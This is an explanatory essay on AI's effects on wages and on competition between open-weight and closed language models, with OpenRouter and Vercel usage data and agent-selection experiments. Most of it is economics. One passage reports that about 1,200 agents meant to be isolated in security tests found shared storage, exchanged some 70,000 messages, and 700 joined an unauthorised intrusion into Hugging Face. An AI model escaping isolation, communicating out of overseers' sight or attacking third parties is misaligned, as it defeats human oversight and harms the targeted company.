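What the people in this example earn depends on the price of AI time. An hour of their calls saves 12 minutes of AI time. If AI time costs $100 an hour, no company will pay more than $20 for those calls. A worker who turned down the job could still draft one contract an hour, which would take the AI three minutes and is therefore worth $5. Pay therefore ends up between $5 and $20 an hour. If the price of AI time falls to $2.50 an hour, people still take the calls and the company still gets its 300 extra contracts, but pay falls to between 12.5 and 50 cents an hour.

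Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. The 50-cent wage buys as many contracts as the $20 wage did, because contracts have become cheaper too. But rent and food may not have become cheaper, so the worker may struggle to pay for them.

The ceiling holds wherever buyers accept the AI's work as equal to a person's. Besides computing, the AI's cost includes the software maker's profit and the cost of having someone check the results, and in many jobs these may exceed the cost of computing for years. The ceiling also applies only to that task, so someone with better-paid work elsewhere will stop taking calls.

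### Scarce computing, scarce land and the human touch

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) uses this ceiling to work out what happens to pay in the very long run. He assumes that computers can eventually do any work with a finite amount of computing and that the supply of computing grows without limit. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes α units of computing, and each unit adds A to output, the hour is worth Aα. People who compete with AI earn that amount, because their work frees computing for other uses.

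Some work may be left entirely to people. Restrepo calls a task "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and gives hospitality and arts and crafts as possible examples. People who do such work earn less than Aα, since otherwise automating it would be profitable. "Bottleneck" tasks, such as producing energy, have to grow with the rest of the economy, so AI eventually does them even if people do too. Ricardo's principle doesn't prevent this because, as Restrepo notes, a country much larger than its trading partner usually goes on making both goods and so sets their relative price.

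In Restrepo's model, wages stop growing but are on average higher than before AI, while labour's share of income falls to zero. If workers earn $60 of every $100 today and the owners of computing earn $40, a hundredfold rise in computing income with no change in wages would cut labour's share to about 1.5%. Measured by share of income, workers would be almost completely displaced, even though their pay had not fallen.

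Scarce computing can also protect jobs in the meantime. British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* argues that if AI is cheaper at every task but much better at some than others, companies should use their limited computing for the tasks AI does best and keep people on the rest. But according to the essay, human labour has no role left if AI is a perfect substitute for people and cheaper at everything.

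Matthew Barnett reaches a much gloomier conclusion about wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.) He uses a standard production function,

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. If AI can do everything workers do, each copy adds to L. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output:

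wage = a A L^(a − 1) K^b W^c

Take a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If the labour supply grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage still falls by 37%, because land is fixed. Better technology can make up for this, but A would have to rise by nearly 60% if capital keeps pace and more than sixfold if it doesn't.

Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation may keep wages up for many years. But he argues that technology has physical limits, and that land and energy will matter most once technology approaches those limits. In the past, starvation put a floor under wages, because workers who could not feed themselves died and labour became scarcer. If AI can replace workers, the floor is the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence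 within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about fixed resources. In Restrepo's economy, an extra unit of computing adds as much to output when computing is abundant as when it is scarce, whereas in Barnett's it adds less and less because land runs short. Barnett's argument is more convincing about the distant future, since land and energy are finite. It is much less informative about the next 20 years, when the result depends on how well technology and construction keep up, and his 1 in 3 probability is a guess.

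In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold and then cause them to collapse. As long as production needs people for some tasks, automating the others makes those people more valuable. Once machines can do the remaining tasks too, human labor is no longer scarce.

Wages could stay up for longer if people want some work done by humans because humans do it. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) raise this possibility in *The Economics of Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind essay, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). Their examples of such "relational" work are care, education and in-person experiences. If people always spent 10% of their income on this work, pay for it would rise with the economy, and labour's share of income would never reach zero.

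Restrepo doubts that the preference would last. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless AI matched the best in the world, or keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked a human touch. His objection applies to services that people buy for their results, but not to a football match or a friend's wedding speech, where replacing the person would defeat the purpose. Horse racing still needs horses for the same reason, but it uses very few.

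### Teams of people against copies of one AI

The wage arguments so far compare one person with one AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), the working paper behind the essay, instead models competition between firms. Its example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers with the reverse scores, and two coordinators, who score 1 at both but help others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, so a low average in either skill keeps it low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, while a coder and a writer together average 5 at each skill and so have a competence of 5.

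An AI with a competence of 1.69 matches the average of these fourteen people tested one at a time. It still loses to their teams because each copy has the same weaknesses, so a thousand copies are no more balanced than one. 新智元 reports that the researchers also tested 100 people in six subjects and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

The AI lowers wages even though nobody loses a job:

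| | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Firms made up of AI copies add to the supply of what people produce, which lowers its price and people's wages. When the AI becomes better than any specialist, the coordinators earn the most, even though they came last on every individual test, because AI firms need them to get the copies working together.

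Coordination also determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, output per worker is highest at a size of

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the firm's average coordination score. At 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, each extra worker raises everyone's output, so there is no best size and one giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb what it makes. These are the increasing returns of Arthur's model, but they arise inside a firm. Small markets can still support firms of people, because a giant firm has no room there to use its scale.

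Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. Imas and colleagues ran two further cases in which people stop working if they would earn less than 1. In one, AI steadily improves at coding and writing, and a mixed firm cuts its specialists from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). In the other, only the AI's coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms of people and all twelve lose their jobs.

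The researchers stress that these are model results, not forecasts, and they chose the numbers to make the mechanism visible. 新智元 adds that regulation, competition between AI companies and limited computing could all stop one firm from taking over. The second case is still a useful warning, because an observer could not tell from stable employment how close the drop was.

AI teams are well short of the threshold, according to measurements that 新智元 reports. Their output grows with the number of agents raised to a power of between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by 39–60%. A power above 1 would mean increasing returns. Imas and colleagues also cite 2025 tests in which teams of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, but the models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent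 breakthroughs.

One incident suggests that the ability may be more advanced than these figures suggest. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks, but it also shows that hundreds of agents organised themselves without instructions.

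### Pay, entry-level jobs and AI

In a note on the essay, Imas writes that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment or market structure. Employment figures could therefore look normal well after AI has begun to weaken workers' position. The paper describes a labour market today with no large changes in employment, but with leaner start-ups, flatter hierarchies and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Most executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues also saw no effect of AI on employment over three years.

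Young workers seem to be doing worse. 新智元 reports that entry-level employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, and starting pay by 4.2%, while senior jobs and salaries have held steady or risen. Start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer staff than comparable ones.

AI could well be part of the cause, and the pattern fits the model, in which people who direct work do better than people who carry it out. But the figures don't show how much of the pattern is due to AI. When firms become cautious for any reason, they can most easily cut back by hiring fewer beginners, and occupations exposed to AI may also be affected by higher interest rates or a slump in their own industry. The start-up comparison has a further problem, because founders who build around AI may have wanted small teams anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms that got access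 to AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their business.

Average pay can also mislead. Suppose a firm has ten senior staff on $100,000 and ten juniors on $50,000. It stops hiring, and five juniors leave. Average pay rises from $75,000 to about $83,000, though nobody has had a raise. The juniors the firm would have hired do not appear in its records.

Even a large effect may be hard to see. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme" scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI. If that pay would otherwise have grown by 10%, it would instead fall by less than 3%, and people could easily blame the fall on something else.

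### Assets, votes and spending

Horses disappeared because farmers decided how many to breed, and stopped breeding them when their work no longer paid. Employers do not decide how many people there are, so machines could displace human labour from almost all paid work without any fall in the human population. Whether people would live well depends on what they have besides their labour.

Some workers own assets. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, partly because they also earn income from investments. Whether that income makes up for lost wages depends on how much each person owns. A household with a $60,000 salary and $100,000 invested at 4% gets $4,000 a year from its investments. If the return quadrupled and the salary vanished, its annual income would fall from $64,000 to $16,000.

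Unlike horses, people can vote to make up the difference by taxing the owners of computing and sharing out the proceeds. Korinek points out that tax systems currently rely on people having labour income, so governments would have to find a new source of revenue just as more people needed support. The conditions for displacement include whether the loser is protected, and votes can provide that protection for as long as governments answer to voters.

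People are also customers, but this gives them only limited protection against being impoverished. Companies need customers with money, who need not be the people they used to employ. Imas and the economist Phil Trammell discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why a collapse in demand is unlikely. Money that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it on other things or invest it in more machines. Korinek similarly says that an economy could run entirely by and for machines.

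### People who let AI do the work

AI can also displace people's skills when they all keep their jobs. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people who copy how their more successful colleagues use AI. Some use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result. The rest don't use it.

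In each round, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. On average they fall short, by an amount that depends on the typical learning error, α. Their results also vary, and β measures how much. A few people end up better than the person they learned from, and in the next round the group learns from the best of them. The researchers assume that AI reduces both the errors and the variation. In their main comparison, complementary use of AI cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half.

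With α = 5, β = 1 and 1,000 people in a group, the model's formula gives these averages:

| | Average skill, compared with the person they copied | Progress of the best person per round, if everyone does the same |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In a mixed group, the substituters have the highest average skill in every round, so others copy them. Zhong and colleagues put the payoffs from their simulations into the replicator equation and found that substitution displaces both other strategies. But a group of substituters improves the most slowly, because its members all produce much the same thing and hardly anyone does exceptionally well. In their simulations, the group that started with complementary users fell behind at first and moved ahead after 18 rounds.

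The outcome can change when people mostly copy members of their own group. The researchers divided 1,000 people into three groups and had them look within their own group for someone to copy 85% of the time. Complementary use then spread to all three groups, because the group that adopted it pulled ahead before substituters from elsewhere could take it over. As with Muir's hens, competition between groups decided the outcome. In a wider set of runs, however, complementary use won reliably only when people looked within their own group more than 90% of the time, and few professions are that closed.

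Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that little direct evidence supports their model. It assumes that AI only helps people learn from one another, so all progress comes from unusually skilled people. If AI also makes discoveries, a group that leaves the work to it may not fall behind. The model also assumes that everyone uses the same AI system. People who use several systems, or compare their answers, might keep more of the variety that the substituters lose.

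## Cheap and expensive language models, 2025 to 2026

American farmers took forty years to replace horses with tractors, but a company can replace one language model with another in minutes, often by changing one line of code. Prices and scores on standard tests are public. If competition removes less efficient AI systems anywhere, it should do so in this market.

The cheapest models are mostly open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Several companies can sell access to the same model, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are available only from their makers and the makers' partners. Sellers of both kinds charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

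### What OpenRouter can show

Most AI companies keep their usage figures secret. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. It charges a fee of about 5% and can send each request to the cheapest or fastest seller (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that more than five million developers use it. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, so researchers can compare rival companies on the same measure.

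The OpenRouter sample is small and unusual. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that just under 1% of the market passes through OpenRouter. The data leave out chatbot subscriptions, companies that buy directly from a lab, and open-weight models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than other buyers. If expensive models keep their customers there, they will probably keep them elsewhere, but a sudden loss of customers on OpenRouter is much weaker evidence about the wider market.

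### The cheaper models of 2025

In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet they handled less than 30% of tokens, and their share had been falling since August.

No closed model came to dominate the market either. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led it at some point during the year. The ten most-used models in December had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Programmers wanted models close to the most capable ones available, while people who used models for translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. Even models with similar test scores led the market for different uses.

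When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet family, the model drew most of its users from the previous Sonnet and few from other companies' models. Demirer and colleagues also found that, among firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure service, more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work.

Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average and earned more than 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much as open-weight models but led by only about 10% on the main tests, and open-weight models usually caught up within three to six months.

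Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open-weight one was cheaper and did better on the tests. Moving that work to the open-weight models would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57–80% of the platform's revenue. They put the whole market at $35.1 billion, and their preferred estimate of the saving across it is $24.8 billion a year. Other ways of scaling up gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

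The total is rough because Nagle and Yue assume that the other 99% of the market behaves like OpenRouter's customers. They also compare models only on price and test scores, and they acknowledge that customers may have had good reasons for their choices that neither measure captures. If so, part of the $24.8 billion bought something of value.

### The reversal of 2026

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of that December to 78% in the week of 23 November. This rise corresponds to an s of about 210% a year in the replicator equation, fifteen times the average for tractors. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

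Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway and publishes monthly figures. Its *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with open-weight models, went from under 1% of tokens to 17% in one month. By October, open-weight models handled more than 70% of Vercel's tokens, according to heise online (2026).

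*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of Vercel's tokens in August 2026 and accounted for 14% of estimated spending. These shares imply that customers paid about 7.8 times as much per token for closed models. If customers bought 100 units of tokens for $100, they paid $14 for 56 open-weight units, or $0.25 each, and $86 for 44 closed units, or about $1.95 each.

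The same calculation works for other months. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the July figures from Vercel's next monthly index.

| | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token, compared with an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 | 20% | under 5% | 6 times |
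| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | over 9 times |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 times |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 times |

According to OpenRouter, open-weight models took over in 2026 partly because customers began using agents on a large scale and these models became good enough to run them. Price alone cannot explain the change, since open-weight models were already far cheaper in 2025, when most customers ignored them.

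These ratios compare models of unequal quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model costs 60% as much as the leading closed model and scores only three points lower on a common index of test scores. The average price gap is much wider because most open-weight tokens go to small, cheap models such as DeepSeek's Flash series.

Closed models lost share while their use grew. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Closed models' tokens rose from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion, nearly fifteenfold. Total spending grew 8.4-fold between January and November, so spending on closed models must have grown at least sixfold. The slower of Lewontin's two strains of bacteria also lost share while its numbers rose. Open-weight models could have gained all their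 share from new work rather than from customers moving existing tasks.

Some work probably did move. Vercel reports that Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in one month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter spending on programming fell from 76% in January to 39% in November. The Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu together reached 34%, up from 4% a year earlier.

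Spending data from outside the two gateways show a smaller change. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, showing that the price American firms pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

### Why some customers pay thirty times as much

On OpenRouter, a million tokens from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 cost about $0.02, and a million from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.59. According to Zhang, Opus accounted for 3.5% of the tokens that customers used for writing software in October and November, but 27% of what they spent on those tokens.

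One likely reason is that tokens are often a small part of the cost of a task. Suppose an agent needs ten million tokens to fix a bug. That costs 20 cents with DeepSeek and $5.90 with Opus. If an engineer who earns $60 an hour has to spend six extra minutes correcting the cheaper model's work, the saving is gone. Manuelli and Seshadri likewise found that the price of horses mattered little compared with the cost of the labour needed to use them. DeepSeek's model may therefore fix fewer bugs per dollar once labour is counted, even though it provides about thirty times as many tokens per dollar.

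Standard tests can miss this kind of difference. Mozilla's report finds that open-weight and closed models can both do tasks that take a person up to eight hours, but only closed models can do tasks that take eight to twelve. Open-weight models reach that length about four months later. By then, the best closed models can do even longer tasks, so there is always some work that only closed models can do.

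That advantage may not last. According to Mozilla, closed models currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do. The task length that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, though small errors in either trend would change that date a great deal.

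Most customers don't need models to do the longest tasks. Of the ten models with the highest scores on the same index in November, only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled more than 1% of OpenRouter's tokens. Companies increasingly divide their work between models, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that several send simple requests to cheaper ones. Uber, which had spent its annual AI budget in three months, has since reduced the cost of an average session by 52%. In Vercel's data from the first months of 2026, customers with the largest workloads used more than 30 different models on average. A company that divides its work this way has a use for both cheap and expensive models, much as glucose and acetate gave L and S separate supplies in Lenski's flask.

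In May, DeepSeek's share at Vercel jumped to 17%, but customers paid almost 20% more per token on average than in April. Other customers must have moved to more expensive models or more expensive kinds of use that month, which more than offset DeepSeek's lower prices.

### Trust and habit

Large companies have been slower to adopt open-weight models than the token figures suggest. In June, these models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used any of them in live products, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A minority of heavy users can therefore account for much of the shift to open-weight models.

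Nagle and Yue suggest that some buyers may trust established brands more or avoid foreign models. An American company can protect its data by running a Chinese open-weight model on American servers, but it may still distrust how the model was trained. Customers do care about privacy. Zhang reports that accounts that forbid sellers to keep their data made up 22% of spending on OpenRouter in 2026, up from 9% a year earlier.

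Differences in trust and service may also explain why sellers of an identical product can charge very different prices. Fifty companies sold access to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 on OpenRouter, and the most expensive charged 17 times as much as the cheapest. Bertrand's merchants, whom Hardin quoted, could not have coexisted at such different prices. But the companies on OpenRouter offered the same model with different speeds, reliability and capacity. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that when one seller of a model cut its price by 10%, its sales rose by only slightly more than 10%.

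Habit seems to explain less. Tunguz (2025) reports that most models on OpenRouter lost 60–70% of their users within a month, although OpenAI kept a strong position in scientific work, perhaps because researchers had adopted ChatGPT early. Customers with strong habits would not have changed models so often or moved most of their tokens to open-weight models within a year. Switching still takes some work, such as adapting tools to work with any model, but much less than the weeks of retraining that keep typists on QWERTY.

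Customers who stayed with closed models may still be choosing their lab out of habit. A company that moves from one Claude model to the next changes models several times a year without ever considering another lab, so we can't infer much about customers' loyalty to a lab from how often they switch models.

### Agents and the price of tokens

OpenRouter classifies customers' access keys as human or agentic, based on signs such as how often they use tools and how quickly requests follow one another. Agentic keys sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. An average agentic request carried 86,200 tokens in October, 24 times as many as a human one, because an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step.

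In early January, tokens cost $1.00 per million on agentic keys and $0.82 on human keys. By the week of 9 November, those prices had fallen to $0.12 and $0.41. Developers usually choose the model, and OpenRouter notes that a person may be closely supervising an agentic key, so these prices don't show that agents shop for the lowest price.

Much of the fall also came from caching, not from changing models. Sellers can store text that a model has already processed and charge less when an agent sends it again. Fresh input costs nearly eight times as much as this cached input. According to Zhang, the cached part of agents' input rose from 55% to 91% over the year, which by itself would cut the cost of input by about 60%. The price agents paid fell by 88%, so there were other causes.

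凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives OpenRouter's own breakdown of the 84% fall in the average price across all customers. Caching contributed 33%, the move to open-weight models 28%, and the growing proportion of input 16%. New models with lower prices contributed only 3%. Customers saved money mostly by reusing text and choosing models that were already cheap.

Small price differences nevertheless matter more when agents use the models. A person who asks ten questions a day will hardly notice whether they cost a tenth of a cent or three cents. A company whose agents make a million requests a day will notice, and it can test two models on the same work and count the failures. If agents' share of usage keeps rising, selection on price should become stronger, at least where failures are easy to detect.

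### Models that users wanted to keep

Individual models disappear much faster than the companies that make them. According to Zhang, 84% of OpenRouter's tokens in November went to models less than three months old. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks on Vercel's gateway. If a model lost half its remaining traffic every six weeks, it would have about 1/400 of its original traffic after a year.

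Sometimes a company removes a model that people still want. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people liked the model, since free users could no longer choose it.

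The maker of a closed model can keep it available or withdraw it, whatever customers prefer. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because anyone with suitable computers can keep running it. Older open-weight models have still lost customers. Meta's Llama models once handled a third of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens and now handle less than 0.1%. Llama is still available, so customers displaced it by choosing other models. Enthusiasts may still run it on their own machines, but OpenRouter cannot count that use.

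### Displacement or coexistence

There is a strong case that competition displaces individual models. A model can lose nearly all its users within a year, whether or not it was cheap. Closed and open-weight models have so far coexisted as groups, but their relative shares are still changing.

Spending is a better guide to the closed labs' future than tokens are, because labs need money to build new models. Closed labs still lead by almost three to one in spending on OpenRouter. As in Nelson and Winter's theory, a lab with more revenue can expand faster if it has money left after covering its higher costs. But open-weight models' share of spending has also risen, from under 5% in 2025 to just over 25%. If closed models were permanently protected from competition in expensive work, that share should have stayed roughly constant while open-weight models took the cheap work.

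Developers can also train a model to imitate another model's output, which is called distillation. To the extent that open-weight labs learn from closed models this way, they need the closed labs to stay ahead, much as S needed L. If the closed labs failed, open-weight models might improve more slowly too.

Cheap and expensive models will probably coexist for the next year or two, because customers still pay more for the hardest tasks and spending on closed models is growing. After that, their coexistence depends mainly on whether closed labs can keep their lead of about four months. If open-weight models could do every task equally well, closed labs would have to cut prices or keep only the customers who paid more for trust or service, or out of habit.

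Total token counts won't soon show whether the advantage of open-weight models shrinks as they spread, because large weekly swings can hide a trend for months. In the week to 7 December 2026, the leading DeepSeek model handled 28% fewer tokens than the week before and Claude Opus 5.5 handled 46% more, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. If s stayed at 210% for a full year, open-weight models' share of tokens would rise from 78% to about 97% by November 2027. A share that levelled off near 80% would instead suggest that their advantage was shrinking.

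Data that tracked the same customers and tasks over time would better show whether companies move existing work to cheaper models or use those models only for new work. Researchers would also need to sort the tasks by difficulty and include the cost of checking and correcting the results. If closed models lost spending even on the hardest tasks, displacement would be under way. If they lost the easy tasks but kept winning new and harder ones, closed and cheaper models could coexist for as long as people kept finding harder tasks.

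## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

OpenRouter's figures show which models customers dropped, but not how much prices, quality and habits each mattered, because all three changed at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can choose the rule for which agents survive, run the same market several times, and compare it with one where agents survive at random.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) put populations of twenty agents under selection. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

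### Twenty agents and an arithmetic test

In every round, all agents had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), without a calculator. Agents started with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were also fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote.

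An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, asked the model to rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rule. The agents also got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they could not have planned to exploit the market. Any adaptation had to come from some prompts surviving and others disappearing, as with Alchian's travellers.

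Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times for 25 rounds. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, without money. In each round of the neutral condition, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. This shows how prompts change when a model keeps rewriting them without selection.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Final share of the leading lineage |
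|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points even without selection. That rise could be due to chance, since there were only ten runs, but it is half as large as the rise in the market with fines. The model may tend to write prompts that encourage careful work. If so, selection in the token market had to overcome that tendency. Pilgrim and colleagues credit selection with both changes in the token market and with the higher accuracy in the market with fines, but not with that market's higher token use, which was not clearly above the neutral level.

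### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens had a price

Accuracy and token use are what biologists call correlated traits. They share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. A language model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the intermediate steps, and every step uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. It was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the two markets, so it came from the model, not selection.

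Suppose half the agents in a population write out their reasoning, use 400 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The other half answer immediately, use 100 tokens and are right 10% of the time. Average accuracy is 45%. If token charges bankrupt the first half and copies of the second half replace it, average accuracy falls to 10%, even though accuracy was not part of any rule.

The evolved prompts show the same thing. In the late rounds of the market with fines, agents had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, they had "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

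### Cheap answers and correct answers

Whether the token market made agents more efficient depends on what counts as output. Tokens per answer fell by almost half, from 309 to 160, but tokens per *correct* answer (tokens divided by accuracy) roughly doubled, from about 840 to 1,600. In the market with fines, where tokens were free, tokens per correct answer fell to about 470, even though agents wrote more. Charging for tokens therefore produced agents that used more than three times as many tokens per correct answer as agents in the market with fines.

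Most real buyers care about both cost and accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both, and their averages allow a rough prediction. Suppose a buyer pays v units for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and each token costs the agent 1 unit. Careful agents like the survivors of the market with fines would earn 0.94v − 443 per question, and agents like the survivors of the token market would earn 0.10v − 160. The careful agents would earn more than the others if a correct answer were worth more than about 337 units, and they would make a profit if it were worth more than about 470.

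That protection depends on the buyer checking the answers. A buyer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones pays for both, which recreates the token market. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to succeed less where someone verifies the work, but point out that in some fields nobody can verify it, or nobody does.

### How far one lineage spread

Each of the twenty founding agents started with 5% of the population. In the token market, the leading lineage ended with 93% on average, and in eight of the ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. In the neutral condition, the leading lineage reached 32% through drift alone, so a lineage can grow sixfold without being any better than the others. Both conditions replaced about two agents a round, so the gap between 93% and 32% reflects selection.

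The market with fines was less one-sided. About five founding lineages survived, and the leading one held 47%. One likely reason is that agents there could become accurate enough to stay in business. An agent that is right more than 80% of the time earns more than it loses in fines, and by the end the average was 94%. Bankruptcies averaged only 0.74 a round, which left few places for the best lineage to take over. As with Alchian's firms, making a profit was enough to survive. In the token market, an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to break even, but the average was still 160 in the last round, so agents kept failing.

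Pilgrim and colleagues say the experiment shows that selection can have these effects, not how often it does. They used one model and one kind of task, and their agents never traded or communicated. During a pilot, they also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The two markets differ in both fines and token charges, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

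### Cooperation under selection

Accuracy helps an agent, at least where someone pays for it. A cooperating agent gives something up to benefit others, so one might expect selection to remove cooperation. In experiments, whether cooperation survived has depended on the model, group size and the starting mix.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a donor game. In each round, one agent in each pair could give away part of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but a donor is better off in that round if it keeps everything. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see what its partner had recently given to someone else. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

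Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose in several runs and then crashed. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is of historical interest only, but the effect of initial generosity may be more general. First-generation agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% in the two Claude runs where cooperation did not grow, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three where it did. Five runs are very few, but this is what one would expect if generosity benefits an agent only once enough others are generous, a form of frequency dependence that favours common types.

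Selection may not explain all of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a neutral condition that could separate this bias from the effect of selection.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users. Each user had an assistant based on one of three models, with instructions to be either collective or selfish. The users played in groups of 4 or 64. Each then compared earnings with one other user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 generations in each of three games:

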